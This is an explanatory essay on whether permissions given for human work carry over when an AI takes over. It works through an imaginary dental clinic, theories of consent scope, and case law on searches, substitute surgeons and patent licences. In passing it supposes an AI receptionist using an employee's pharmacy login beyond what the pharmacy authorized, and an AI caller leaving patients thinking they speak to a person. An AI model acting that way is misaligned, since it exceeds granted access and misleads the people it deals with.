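# Does consent given to a human process carry over when an AI takes over?

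## The question and the kinds of permission it concerns

A permission lets someone do something that would otherwise wrong another person or exceed their own powers. A patient allows a clinic to phone her, an insurer allows a clerk to decide claims, and a company allows an employee to log in to its accounts. Until recently, a human almost always did these tasks, and few people who gave such permissions thought about any alternative. AI systems now hold phone conversations, search files and operate online accounts, often in place of an employee. Many of the permissions those employees relied on were given before the AI systems existed.

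A grantor (the person or body that gives a permission) permits an act, and the holder (whoever receives the permission) carries it out through a human process. The holder then puts an AI system in the human's place, a change called *substitution* here. The question is whether the permission covers what the AI does.

When an AI takes over a human process, the conduct changes but the permission stays the same. Whether the permission still applies therefore depends on its scope, meaning the set of acts it covers, including who may do them, how, why and until when. What determines that scope is disputed, and the philosopher Dougherty's book *The Scope of Consent* (2021) is devoted to the question. How well the AI works is a separate matter, since a clinic's AI could be more accurate and more polite than its staff and still phone people who never agreed to calls from an AI.

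The question is harder for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software on someone's behalf and choose some of the steps themselves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes existing consent mechanisms as poorly suited to them. A single instruction can trigger a chain of smaller actions across several services and other agents, with no human present. Unless someone has defined the scope of the original consent, it can keep extending to parties the grantor never meant to deal with.

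### A dental clinic in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 a patient gives a dental clinic her mobile number "so reception can call about appointments". In 2026 the clinic brings in an AI to do the receptionist's work. Five things might then happen:

- (a) The AI phones her with a reminder.
- (b) The AI searches her record to choose whom to offer tooth whitening.
- (c) Transcripts of the AI's calls become training data.
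- (d) The AI uses the receptionist's login to enter a pharmacy's online portal.
- (e) The AI phones her although she left the clinic two years ago.

The imaginary clinic is in the United States for questions of telephone law and in the European Union for questions of data law, because the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires prior express consent for many calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and EU law restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes.

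The technology is fairly ordinary. Curve Dental (2026), which sells software to dental practices, announced in November that it would soon launch an office phone system with an AI receptionist. A patient in Illinois has already sued over something close to variants (b) and (c). In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC et al* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois considered the complaint of Megan Lisota, who had phoned her dental practice several times over two years about appointments. Heartland, a company that does non-clinical work for dental practices, had moved those practices to a RingCentral phone system, whose AI transcribed and analysed calls as they happened. Lisota alleged that Heartland used the results to find missed chances to book appointments, that RingCentral used call data to improve its own products, and that she had consented to none of it.

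The court accepted that an unannounced listener on the line is an injury a person can sue over, but it ruled against Lisota because the federal Wiretap Act exempts a communications provider that acts in the ordinary course of its business. It found that RingCentral could not deliver the service it sold without listening and transcribing, and it treated the training as at least incidental to that service. The same judge dismissed the class action on 24 July, again because of the exemption, as Busch reports in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO* (a DSO is a dental service organization such as Heartland). The result therefore did not depend on what Lisota had agreed to. It establishes that one statute did not forbid the listening, but leaves open what a patient permits when she calls her dentist.

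### Consent, authorization and delegation

The receptionist at the imaginary clinic works under three permissions, each from a different party. The patient consents to calls, the clinic delegates the calling to the receptionist, and the pharmacy authorizes the receptionist to enter its portal. When an AI takes over the desk, whether each permission carries over is a separate question. The clinic can extend only the permission it gave, so a manager's approval of the AI doesn't settle the question for the patient or the pharmacy.

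*Consent* is an act by which a person makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong them. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes its effect as a release from duties. Manson, in an encyclopedia entry titled *The Scope of Consent*, points out that a person who consents keeps her rights and makes a limited exception to them, which allows some parties to do some things. Her consent does not release those parties from duties they owe to anyone else. If a receptionist has promised her employer to make no calls after six, a patient who is happy to take evening calls cannot free her from that promise.

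*Authorization* is the grant of a power or a right of access by a person, an institution or a statute. Manson contrasts individual consent with the "building consent" that many governments require for new homes. The official who signs a building consent has some discretion, but the power belongs to the post, and planning criteria limit its use. No such criteria limit the patient at the clinic, who may give out her number for a good reason, for a bad one or on a whim.

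In computing, "authorization" can mean access privileges granted to a "user, program, or process", according to one of the definitions collected in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute. Under that definition, software can hold an authorization just as an employee can. In variant (d), however, the software uses an authorization that was issued to an employee, and the definition does not imply that it may.

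*Delegation* means giving another party a task and the authority to act on one's behalf. Its legal form is agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of US law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees to do so. A summary of the doctrine on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) adds that the agent gains the power to affect the principal's legal relations.

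Unlike the other two kinds of permission, delegation also imposes duties on the holder. Someone who has consent to borrow a camera does not have to borrow it. But according to the American Law Institute, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within the authority given, follow lawful instructions, and not use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes. The receptionist owes these duties to the clinic but not to the patient, who never appointed her.

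Writers on AI agents have kept much of this structure. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as assigning a task and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability with it, so handing over the work alone is not delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) adds that outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific action. The pharmacy learns none of this when software logs in with a receptionist's password.

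### Claims, liberties and powers

The American jurist Hohfeld's vocabulary makes the differences clearer. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations, and he set out to distinguish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his system as widely accepted, despite disputes over detail. Three of his terms matter most for permissions.

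A *claim* corresponds to a duty owed by someone else. If a landowner has a claim that a neighbour stay off the land, the neighbour has a duty to the landowner to stay off. A *liberty* (Hohfeld preferred "privilege") is the absence of a duty. The owner may walk on the land because she has no duty to keep off it. A *power* is the ability to change relations like these by choice. Someone who receives an offer of land by post can bind the seller by mailing an acceptance.

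Consent, in these terms, is the use of a power to waive a claim. It leaves the other party with a liberty, but need not leave them with anything more. In Hohfeld's example, the owners of a salad tell a man that he may eat it, but do not promise to let go of the dish. He wrongs nobody if he manages to eat it, and they do not wrong him if they hold on too tightly for him to eat. Similarly, the clinic may ring the patient about appointments, but she has no duty to answer.

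Delegation confers powers. Hohfeld analysed agency as a grant of powers to the agent, for example to sell the principal's property or to commit the principal to a contract. The agent can then change the principal's legal position. Authorization can confer a liberty or a power. The pharmacy's login gives the receptionist a liberty to look things up, and if she can also place orders through the portal, it gives her a power.

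A person can have a legal power without the liberty to use it. A landowner who has promised one neighbour never to sell to another still has the power to make a valid sale to the second neighbour but, as regards the first, no liberty to do so. Hohfeld distinguished both from the physical ability to do what the sale requires. Variant (d) involves all three. The password gives the AI the ability to open the portal, but it does not establish that the AI has a liberty to enter or the power to place an order there that binds the clinic.

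Hohfeld also separated the events that create a legal relation from the relation itself, a distinction that bears on the phrase "carry over". He criticised the words "license" and "authority" for blurring the two. An offer, he wrote, is complete once it arrives, and the other side's power to accept remains open afterwards. Likewise, the patient's remark at the desk in 2023 was over in seconds, but the clinic's liberty to call may have lasted until 2026. A signed form in the filing cabinet is evidence that the remark took place, though it may help only a little in deciding how far the liberty reached and whether it still exists.

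### What a substitution can change

Replacing the receptionist with an AI can change who acts, how, for what purpose and in what circumstances. In practice several of these change at once, so it is easy to attribute an objection to the AI when it has another source. Each can also change on its own, and the clearest examples of this don't involve AI.

Sometimes the only change is in who acts. Suppose the clinic hires a call centre to make its reminder calls, and the callers read the receptionist's script to the same patients at the same hours. This change can matter a great deal or not at all. In Manson's example, a woman who lets one man into her home has not given another man permission to enter, but few patients would notice a change of receptionist.

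When a receptionist stops talking to patients and plays them a recording of her own voice, the actor and the purpose stay the same and only the method changes. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) isolate this kind of change for online accounts. They ask whether a user who may do something in her account by hand may also have an automated proxy do it for her, and they treat this as a question about how she uses a right she already has.

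The mode can still matter to a platform because automated use may increase the load on its systems, weaken the signals it uses to detect fraud and expose other people's data. A ban may also simply protect the platform's business, and Zhang and Xu note that the same restriction can serve both purposes. However, the user they discuss lends out her own privileges, whereas the clinic in variant (d) lends out a login that a pharmacy gave to a particular employee, so both the actor and the mode change.

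**Purpose.** The purpose of a call can change while the caller and the phone stay the same, as when a receptionist rings to sell teeth whitening instead of to confirm a booking. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that an agent that reads a website for its user, within the limits the user set and would also be subject to, should not count as a separate party seeking access. If it scrapes training data for the company that made its model, it has exceeded the delegation. The agent and the website can be the same in both cases. Variants (b) and (c) both raise this issue. In (b), the patient gave her number for appointments, and in (c), a transcript made during a call is later used to develop a product.

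**Circumstances.** Time is the plainest circumstance that can limit a permission. In another of Manson's cases, B asks A for a kiss and she says yes. B may kiss her there and then. If he first goes for a forty-minute bike ride, takes a week's holiday, or disappears for twenty years, the people and the act remain the same, but at some point the permission has plainly run out. Variant (e) raises the same issue. A human receptionist who phoned a patient two years after she had left would raise the same doubt, so the doubt doesn't arise from using an AI. But a system that works through an old list may make such calls more often than a person who remembers who has left.

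Scale is a circumstance too. Suppose the clinic has 4,000 patients and a receptionist needs three minutes to read a record. Searching them all for people who might buy whitening would take her 200 hours, or five working weeks, while an AI could do it overnight. The clinic didn't have to forbid such a search in 2023 because no one had time to do it.

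## How the scope of consent is decided

The patient at the imaginary clinic gave her permission with the words "so reception can call about appointments", which did not mention machines. Whether an AI may make the call depends on what that permission covered. Philosophers have tried to decide this by what the person giving consent meant, by what her words communicated, or by the evidence both sides had about her meaning. *The Scope of Consent* examines all three approaches and defends the last.

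Dougherty separates the question of scope from the question of what consent is. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates the difference with a summer home whose owner lets a friend stay there while she is away. One question is whether her consent consisted of a thought or something she said, and another, about scope, is whether the friend may bring a dog. The clinic's question about its AI resembles the question about scope.

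### The grantor's intention

If consent is a state of mind, the natural rule is that it covers exactly what the person giving it intends it to cover. Under Dougherty's version, the Permissive Intention Principle, a person's consent covers an act if and only if she intends to release the other person from a duty not to do it and has no conflicting intention. The argument for the rule starts from autonomy. Consent matters because it gives people control over their own moral boundaries, and control over whether they consent would be worth little without control over what they consent to.

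This rule seems to fail when the person consenting is mistaken. In Woodard's version of the objection, the owner of the summer home says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the friend's dog is a Labrador. The owner never intended to permit a Labrador, yet the friend who brings one seems to have the owner's consent. Woodard thinks this is so even if the owner privately wanted no Labradors. Private willingness is also not always enough for consent. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) retells Dougherty's case of an anarchist who is happy for anyone to use their car but has never said so. A joyrider who breaks in and drives off still lacks consent.

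Woodard points out that a defender of the rule could accept the odd result about the dog. On this reply, the friend had no consent but is blameless, because the invitation looked exactly like consent.

It is unclear what the rule implies for the clinic, because in 2023 the patient probably had no intention about AI callers. If she needed to have them in mind, the clinic lacks permission, but if a general intention to let the clinic call her is enough, it has permission.

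### The public meaning of her words

Consent usually passes between two people, and a purely private event seems a poor way to change what one of them may do to the other. Dougherty therefore considers an account on which consent requires successful communication. On this account, an act is within the scope of consent when the grantor intends to permit it and the other party correctly understands that she does. The argument is again about control, since consenting doesn't really give someone control over another person's behaviour unless that person acts because of the consent.

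This account keeps the requirement of intention, so the Labrador example is a problem for it too. It also makes consent depend on whether the other person hears it clearly. In Ichikawa's example, a neighbour asks to use a back yard, and the owner nods and says "sure, that's fine" as a train drowns out the words. Ichikawa thinks the owner did consent, and that the neighbour, who can't be certain, ought to check.

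The scope of consent could depend on the conventions of language rather than on the speaker's private intention. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, give semantic conventions a key role in settling what a person has agreed to. The words "your dog" apply to a Labrador, whatever breed the speaker had in mind. An advantage of this kind of view is that both parties can find out what the permission covers without knowing each other's thoughts.

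A theory based on convention alone has trouble with speakers who don't know the convention. In Woodard's example, Alex offers to "give neck" to Blake, which is slang for oral sex. Blake says yes because he thinks it means a kiss on the neck. If public meaning always prevailed over private meaning, Blake would have consented to oral sex. Woodard uses the case against Dougherty, whose theory also lets public meaning override a private thought, but it counts at least as strongly against a theory based on convention alone.

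The clinic can rely only partly on how the words are conventionally used. People have long used "call" for recorded messages as well as conversations. "Reception" can mean the people at the front desk or the desk's function within the business, and in 2023 few speakers had reason to choose between these meanings.

### The evidence the parties have

Dougherty's own theory treats consent as behaviour that expresses the grantor's will about how someone else acts. She can express it by giving permission or by issuing a directive, such as a request or an invitation. What the consent covers then depends on a Due Diligence Principle, which Ichikawa sets out in full. An act by the holder is within scope at a given time if and only if:

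1. the grantor is giving consent at that time, or gave it earlier and has not revoked it;
2. the available reliable evidence sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intends her behaviour to apply to the holder's doing this act; and
3. the evidence the holder would have after making the enquiries they ought to make also sufficiently supports it.

Evidence is "reliable" here if both parties must reasonably accept that it bears on the interpretation. It can include conventions, past dealings and what the holder knows of the grantor's character, and none of these automatically outranks the others. Evidence can count as available even if the holder hasn't noticed it. How much support an interpretation needs depends partly on what would happen if the holder got it wrong.

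The argument for the principle is that consent matters because the holder can cite it to justify their conduct to the person who gave it. Suppose the patient complains that she never agreed to hear from a machine. The clinic's manager needs to answer with evidence that she would have to accept as relevant. Under the principle, the evidence is assessed when the act takes place, so what the clinic has learned since 2023 also counts. If she complained to the receptionist last year about her bank's automated phone line, that is evidence that her consent doesn't cover the AI call, whereas having happily booked through the clinic's chatbot is evidence that it does. The manager could also ask her at her next check-up.

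Ichikawa objects that the principle turns a duty to check for consent into a part of consent itself. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor is unsure whether she understood. One would expect the doctor to worry that she *might* not have consented, but Dougherty's principle implies that the doctor should be confident she hasn't, since the evidence is too weak. If the doctor then checks how she speaks and which medical terms she knows, and concludes that she understood, her consent comes to cover the biopsy even though she has done nothing more. Ichikawa prefers to say that she consented all along and that a doctor who fails to check treats her carelessly. Applied to the clinic, Dougherty's principle would mean that it called the patient without her consent, while Ichikawa's view would mean that it was careless about whether it had her consent.

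Another of Ichikawa's objections to Dougherty's principle is closer to the case of the AI receptionist. A fully licensed doctor with a foreign degree has some xenophobic patients, so it is unclear whether any given patient means to permit an operation by a foreign-trained doctor. Dougherty's principle would require the doctor to find out from each patient, and would otherwise count each operation as an assault, even on patients without the prejudice. Ichikawa finds this implausible. If many of the clinic's patients dislike AI callers, the principle similarly implies that AI calls made without asking first lack consent, even when the patient wouldn't mind.

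The parallel is imperfect because making the doctor ask imposes a humiliating burden on someone for the sake of other people's prejudice, whereas the clinic would only need to add a line to a form. A mistaken reminder call also does far less harm than a mistaken operation, so weaker evidence might be enough for it. But this flexibility has a drawback. Woodard complains that people applying the principle must weigh conventions, personalities, stakes and the burden of further enquiry, with no definition of what is reasonable, and that the parties to a real dispute will weigh these differently.

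### A paper bag and a locked briefcase

US courts have a simpler test for police searches. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Florida v. Jimeno* (1991), an officer had overheard Enio Jimeno arranging what sounded like a drug deal, followed his car and stopped it for a traffic offence. He told Jimeno that he suspected the car contained narcotics and that Jimeno could refuse a search. Jimeno said he had nothing to hide and gave permission. The officer found a folded paper bag on the car floor, opened it and found a kilogram of cocaine inside.

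The Florida courts excluded the cocaine from evidence, reasoning that permission to search a car did not include permission to open a closed bag. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, seven to two. It asked what "the typical reasonable person" would have understood by the exchange between the officer and the suspect, Jimeno. The Court reasoned that Jimeno knew the officer was looking for drugs and set no limit on the search, and that a reasonable person knows people generally carry drugs in containers. It added that consent to search a car's trunk very likely does not extend to breaking open a locked briefcase inside it.

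The listener in this test is imaginary, so neither party's private thoughts determine the scope of consent. Tennessee courts have said this explicitly when applying the test, and have also noted that a permission can carry implied limits of time, duration, area and intensity.

Justice Marshall, dissenting, thought that people expect much more privacy in a closed container than in a car, so general permission to search the car leaves it ambiguous, at best, whether the officer may open the bag. The officer could have resolved the ambiguity by asking one more question. Marshall suspected that the majority was letting police take advantage of "the ignorance of a citizen who simply did not anticipate" how they would interpret his words. He also rejected the argument that consent to a search for drugs covers any place drugs might be hidden. Drug couriers sometimes hide drugs inside their bodies,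 but a driver who lets an officer search his car has clearly not agreed to a search of his body.

The patient's silence about AI resembles Jimeno's silence about the bag, but a listener can infer less from it. The majority could treat his silence as meaningful because any adult knows where people keep drugs. In 2023 a typical patient might have expected a recorded reminder, but probably not a machine that would converse with her. The Court also relied on the community's interest in encouraging consent to searches, which help to solve crimes. A dental clinic can claim no comparable interest, and Marshall's answer, that people may stop giving permission if they find that others read it broadly, would apply to the clinic as well.

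### The problem of descriptions

A call from an AI receptionist can be accurately described in many ways. It is a call from the clinic, a call about Tuesday's appointment, a conversation with a language model, and a transfer of the patient's voice to a software company's servers. The patient agreed to the call under the first two descriptions but may never have considered the others.

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill describe consent as a waiver of specific norms. A person who consents to an action under one description may not have consented to it under another. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, similarly describes a customer who waives her right against a hairdresser touching her hair, but not against the hairdresser touching other parts of her body.

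In these terms, the patient waived a norm against ringing her private number. An AI call might stay within that waiver and still wrong her by breaching a norm she left in place, such as one against recording her or misleading her about whom she is talking to. A human receptionist's calls may never have risked breaching those norms.

The waiver view leaves open how to treat a feature that she never considered. Consent can't require her to consider every feature, such as the colour of the clinic's phone, or nobody would ever consent to anything. But if unconsidered features never mattered, consent to a broad enough description would cover almost anything. Sommers's study of ordinary views of consent, discussed below, quotes the philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who met the same difficulty in cases of fraud and wrote that everything depends on how one describes the case.

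What the patient would have said in 2023 if someone had mentioned AI is useful evidence, and a defender of the clinic might appeal to it. But it can't be the whole answer, because a person who would have given permission hasn't necessarily given it. The joyrider, for example, has no permission to take the anarchist's car, although the anarchist would have said yes.

### The argument that consent carries over

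The clinic's case for letting the AI make reminder calls has three premises.

1. The patient permitted a type of act, namely calls from the clinic about appointments.
2. The AI's reminder call is an act of that type.
3. Nothing that she relied on when she gave permission has changed.

Therefore the clinic has her permission for the AI's call.

The first premise replaces her word "reception" with "the clinic". The change is partly justified, because clinics replace receptionists without asking patients for permission again, and patients know this. So her permission was probably not limited to one receptionist, as permission for surgery might be limited to one surgeon. This shows that any human receptionist may call, but not that any caller may. The purpose of the call isn't enough by itself to show that, for the reason Marshall gave about the body search. If "about appointments" were the only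 limit, the clinic could send someone to the patient's workplace to remind her.

If we accept the broad description, the second premise is easy to defend for variant (a), the plain reminder. It fails for variants (b) and (c), because searching patients' records for people who might buy tooth whitening and using transcripts as training data are not calls. A call can also stop fitting its type partway through, for instance if the AI starts advising the patient about a sore tooth.

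The more broadly the first premise describes the act she permitted, the easier it is to show that the AI's call fits the description, but the harder it is to show that she agreed to anything so broad. The safest description of what she agreed to is "a call from a human at the front desk," which the AI's call doesn't fit. The argument works only if the same description makes both premises true.

The third premise deals with conditions that the description left out. She relied on a feature if she would not have given her number without it, perhaps because she is hard of hearing and the receptionist knows to speak slowly. She may also have relied on a limit nobody stated, such as the small number of calls a busy receptionist has time to make. Expecting a feature is not enough, since she may have expected a woman's voice but not cared when a man rang.

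How much her reliance matters depends on what decides the scope of her consent. If her intention decides it, a condition she kept to herself can defeat the clinic's argument. If public meaning decides it, the condition matters only if her words or the setting conveyed it. If evidence decides it, the condition matters if the clinic had a sign of it or would have discovered it by asking the questions it should have asked. The clinic's case is therefore strongest when the patient gave no hint that she cared who called, and the AI gives her the same brief reminder at the same hour. Even then, the manager needs some reason to think that patients like her regard the AI's call as the same sort of thing as a person's call.

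### Deal-breakers

The opposing argument starts with a patient who does care whether a machine calls her. If she had known in 2023 that one would, she would not have given her number. The AI is then what Dougherty calls a deal-breaker, a feature that makes her unwilling, all things considered, to go ahead. Merely disliking the feature would not make it a deal-breaker.

Dougherty developed the idea in work on sexual deception, arguing that lying to get someone into bed is seriously wrong whenever the truth would have been a deal-breaker. Many people think such a lie is only a minor wrong if it is about, say, one's job or hair colour. Dougherty's argument is that sex without morally valid consent is seriously wrong, and that someone who deceives a partner about a deal-breaker does not have valid consent. An example with hair dye supports the second premise. Someone agrees to let a friend apply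 chestnut dye, but the friend has secretly brought pink. The permission was for chestnut, so the friend has no permission to dye the hair pink.

The clinic may not have deceived anyone, since it had no AI in 2023. But the reasoning about the dye doesn't seem to depend on the friend's bad motive. If the friend had picked up the wrong bottle by accident, the permission would still have been only for chestnut. Dougherty treats blame separately and allows that reasonable ignorance of a deal-breaker can excuse someone. On this view, the clinic could wrong the patient without being to blame.

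Deception can also happen later, during the call. Dougherty notes that staying silent can be a way of deceiving people who have certain expectations, though not all concealment is deceptive. A patient who hears a natural voice give the clinic's name may well assume that she is talking to a person. Whether the AI deceives her by not disclosing that it is an AI depends on how common AI callers have become and whether she knows how common they are.

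Critics reply that this view makes too much consent invalid. Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, observes that it would apply to deception about any deal-breaker, not only in sex, and finds this troubling because deception does so much to smooth social life. Jubb also argues that a serious sexual deception may be wrong for reasons that have little to do with consent. In *Not What I Agreed To*, Tilton and Ichikawa compare four deceptions, each of which led someone to agree to sex they would otherwise have refused. Many people would call the lies about identity and a condom sexual assault, but not a lie about someone's interests or tastes. Tilton and Ichikawa explain the difference by arguing that the consent is valid but, in the serious cases, is not consent to the act that took place.

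The problem is worse when the deal-breaker is a private prejudice. Ichikawa points out that Dougherty's 2013 view implied that a person who would sleep only with someone of all-European ancestry is seriously wronged by a partner who doesn't disclose having other ancestry. By the same reasoning, a patient who would refuse calls from anyone with a foreign accent would have a complaint whenever a receptionist with one rang. Dougherty gave up this view in the 2021 book and no longer held that an unspoken deal-breaker limits consent merely because it exists.

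Once the patient says she won't talk to machines, the philosophical accounts agree that the clinic lacks permission for the AI's call. The harder case is a patient who would have said so if the possibility had occurred to her. Asking people to state their deal-breakers is fair when they can foresee what might happen, and in 2023 few dental patients could have foreseen a call from an AI.

### What ordinary people count as consent

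Several of these arguments appeal to what a typical person would understand, which psychologists can study. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers gave American adults short stories in which someone agrees to a proposal because of a lie about a deal-breaker. Participants rated how far the deceived person had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). A different group judged each story.

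| What the lie concerned | Participants | Mean consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sexual partner was married | 100 | 77.2 |
| Whether insurance would cover ankle surgery | 97 | 66.6 |
| What the police were searching for | 58 | 82.5 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 72.6 |
| Termites in a house for sale | 48 | 73.3 |
| A sexual partner's HIV status, where the virus was passed on | 52 | 49.4 |

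Participants still condemned the liars, rating the married man's conduct 85 out of 100 for wrongness. Another survey repeated the first five stories with 252 people, drawn to match the US population, and most again saw consent.

Participants also distinguished lies from threats, so they did not simply count any "yes" as consent. Among 111 people, the mean consent rating was 75.7 for a woman who slept with a man because he lied about being married, and 31.4 when he had instead threatened to spread an embarrassing secret.

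The size of the effect varies with the story, however. In another experiment, 101 people judged a story about a surgeon who fixed a sedated patient's bunion. The mean consent rating was 42.1, below the midpoint of the scale, when he had lied about her insurance to get her agreement, and 7.7 when she had refused outright. Asked to imagine being jurors, 60% called the operation battery when he had lied and 69% when she had refused, a difference too small to be statistically significant. People seem to treat deceived agreement as consent to some degree, but this result doesn't support the stronger claim that they regard it as full consent.

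Two later experiments in the series bear more directly on substitution. In one, 152 people read about a woman who had been deceived about a sexual partner. The mean consent rating was 78.6 when he was secretly married, but 25.9 when he was actually her boyfriend's twin brother. Sommers then tested whether a lie defeats consent because the matter is important to the deceived person or because it changes what the act is. In one story, a volunteer lets a professor examine him in front of medical students, and cares mainly about whether they will learn something. The professor lies either about whether they will learn or about which part of the body he will examine. Across three such stories and 604 participants, people saw less consent when the lie was about the nature of the act, although they recognised that the other lie mattered more to the person deceived.

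This pattern fits the deal-breaker view badly. It suggests that people would ask whether a call from an AI is still "a call from reception", and would give less weight to how strongly this particular patient feels, but not how they would answer that question. The twin brother case shows that changing who acts can change the act, but sex is far more personal than a reminder about a dental appointment.

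Predicting the answer requires knowing which features people treat as essential, without inferring this from their judgements of consent. In *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) tried two linguistic tests of how people mentally represent an action. The "by" test predicted their judgements of consent, but the "basically doing" test did not. Measuring how people divide up actions might eventually help with the problem of descriptions, at least as far as ordinary understanding goes.

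*Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) tested whether judgments of consent depend on how well the person giving it had thought about the choice. In the first experiment, 364 participants read stories about surgery, sex and a police search. On a seven-point scale, they rated consent 5.98 when the person had reasoned carefully, 6.38 when the person was capable of reasoning but hadn't thought at all, and 4.78 when the person lacked the capacity to reason about the choice. A second experiment, with 384 participants, used more concrete failings, such as impulse and peer pressure, and made the thoughtless choice the wrong one for the person. The ratings, in the same order, were 6.15, 5.93 and 5.21, and the difference between the first two was not significant.

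So participants probably wouldn't consider the dental patient's consent invalid just because she gave out her number without much thought. But valid consent can be narrow, and these ratings don't measure how far it extends. None of the experiments replaced a human with an AI. A direct test could keep the patient's words the same, vary whether a receptionist or an AI calls her, and ask participants whether the clinic had her permission for that call.

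Even a clear survey result would not settle what the clinic may do. Sommers warns that surveys measure what people think, that communities can be wrong, and that under the ordinary view she found, what matters to the individual counts for little, even though consent is supposed to protect that individual's choice. How much a survey can show also depends on the theory of scope. If the patient's own intention sets the scope, other people's opinions are only weak evidence of what she intended. If the scope depends on public meaning, or on what the typical reasonable person of *Jimeno* would understand, common understanding helps fix it, and a good survey could come close to answering the question.

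On Dougherty's evidential account, the minority would matter too. In Sommers's studies, between an eighth and a half of respondents disagreed with the majority about deception. If only an eighth of the clinic's 4,000 patients thought their permission did not extend to an AI, that would be 500 people, and the clinic could not tell which ones without asking.

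## Permissions that belong to a particular person

A *personal permission* is one that only the named or intended holder may use. Sommers's story of the twin brother is an extreme case, since agreeing to sex with one man plainly doesn't cover another. Permission for reminder calls is near the other end, because clinics change receptionists without asking their patients. Many permissions in between are less clear, and courts have had to decide who may use them. Nearly all of their decisions concern one human or company replacing another, but they are still a good guide to when a permission is personal.

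### An operation by the wrong surgeon

In May 1977 Thomas Perna went into a New Jersey hospital for tests. Michael Pirozzi, a urologist who had treated him before, recommended surgery to remove kidney stones. Perna said he had specifically asked for Pirozzi to operate, and the consent form he signed authorized "Dr. Pirozzi and his assistants". Pirozzi was off duty on the day of the operation, and two of his partners operated instead. Perna found out only in June, when he returned to hospital with complications.

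The partners don't seem to have been trying to trick Perna. The doctors in their practice shared patients and usually decided just before an operation who would perform it, unless the patient had asked for a particular surgeon. Neither partner knew that the consent form named only Pirozzi. But nothing suggested that Perna knew how the practice worked.

Perna and his wife sued and lost before a jury. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly restricted the couple's evidence and questions. The court explained why such a substitution would be battery, but it did not decide whether these surgeons had committed it.

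The court had to decide whether Perna's claim was for lack of informed consent or for battery. Lack of informed consent is a form of negligence in which a surgeon fails to warn the patient of the risks. Battery is an intentional touching without consent, which includes an operation the patient never agreed to. Perna complained that two other people had operated on him. He accepted that he had agreed to an operation by Pirozzi, and he had no complaint about the warnings. The court reasoned that if the other two operated without his consent, they committed battery, because patients have the right to decide who operates on them as well as whether anyone does.

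To win a battery claim, the patient doesn't have to show that the surgeons fell below professional standards, and he can recover nominal damages even if they did him no harm. A jury could also compensate him for the distress of learning afterwards who had operated. The Superior Court of New Jersey later confirmed that the substitute's good intentions are no defence.

Pirozzi, who wasn't in the operating room, faced a different claim. He had agreed to operate and owed his patient a duty of care. The court thought letting the wrong surgeon operate was malpractice, just as operating on the wrong part of the body would be.

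Patients can give up this right. A group practice may explain that any of its members might operate, and a patient may accept a resident who works under supervision. Perna's form did allow for assistants, but the court took the word to mean people who help the operating surgeon. It quoted an American Medical Association opinion that when the named surgeon merely assists a resident, the resident is the operating surgeon, and the patient must know this. The same test could apply to a surgical robot. A surgeon who guides its arms is still operating, but one who watches while an AI chooses and makes the cuts looks more like the surgeon who assists a resident.

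New Jersey courts have not extended the rule far. In *Howard v. University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey* (2002), a patient alleged that his surgeon had misrepresented his experience and credentials. The state's highest court found the earlier case unhelpful because nobody else had operated in the surgeon's place. It cited Lundmark's *Surgery by an Unauthorized Surgeon as a Battery* (1996), which uses the term "ghost surgery" for an operation by someone the patient never agreed to. In *Walter Starozytnyk et al. v. Dr. Steven M. Reich*, a Superior Court of New Jersey case, a spinal patient was mistaken about which vascular surgeon would assist. He had no proof that the change had injured him, and the trial judge found that he had no claim for battery or for breach of contract or fiduciary duty.

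### Licences, patents and contracts

Outside medicine, the answer depends on the kind of permission. A landowner who lets someone walk across a field, without any contract, gives a *bare licence*. The walker can't sell it or give it to a friend, and the owner can end it at any time. The licence makes lawful what would otherwise be a trespass, but it gives the walker only a liberty, in Hohfeld's terms, and no interest in the land to pass on.

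US courts apply a similar rule to non-exclusive patent licences, which let a company use an invention while the patent holder remains free to license others. In *PPG Industries v. Guardian Industries* (1979), Permaglass had licences to use PPG's glassmaking patents and then merged into Guardian. Guardian argued that it had automatically acquired the licences through the merger, along with everything else Permaglass owned. The Sixth Circuit held that the licences were personal to Permaglass and did not transfer to Guardian.

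*In re CFLC* (1996) reached the same result when a bankrupt computer maker tried to transfer a patent licence to the buyer of its business. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that if licensees could transfer licences freely, a patent holder who licensed a small firm in a distant market might later find its most serious competitor holding the licence. Courts have generally treated non-exclusive copyright licences the same way.

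Contract law, by contrast, usually lets a person who has promised to do something get someone else to do it. Under section 318 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), unless the parties agree otherwise, a promise requires a particular person only to the extent that the other side has a "substantial interest" in having that person perform or control the work. A concert hall has such an interest in the singer it booked, but a bakery rarely has one in who delivers its flour. If the substitute driver fails to turn up, the original supplier is still liable.

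These starting points differ because the bakery is owed a result no matter who drives. The landowner and the patent holder give something up, so they get to choose who benefits. The dental patient who gave out her number is more like the landowner.

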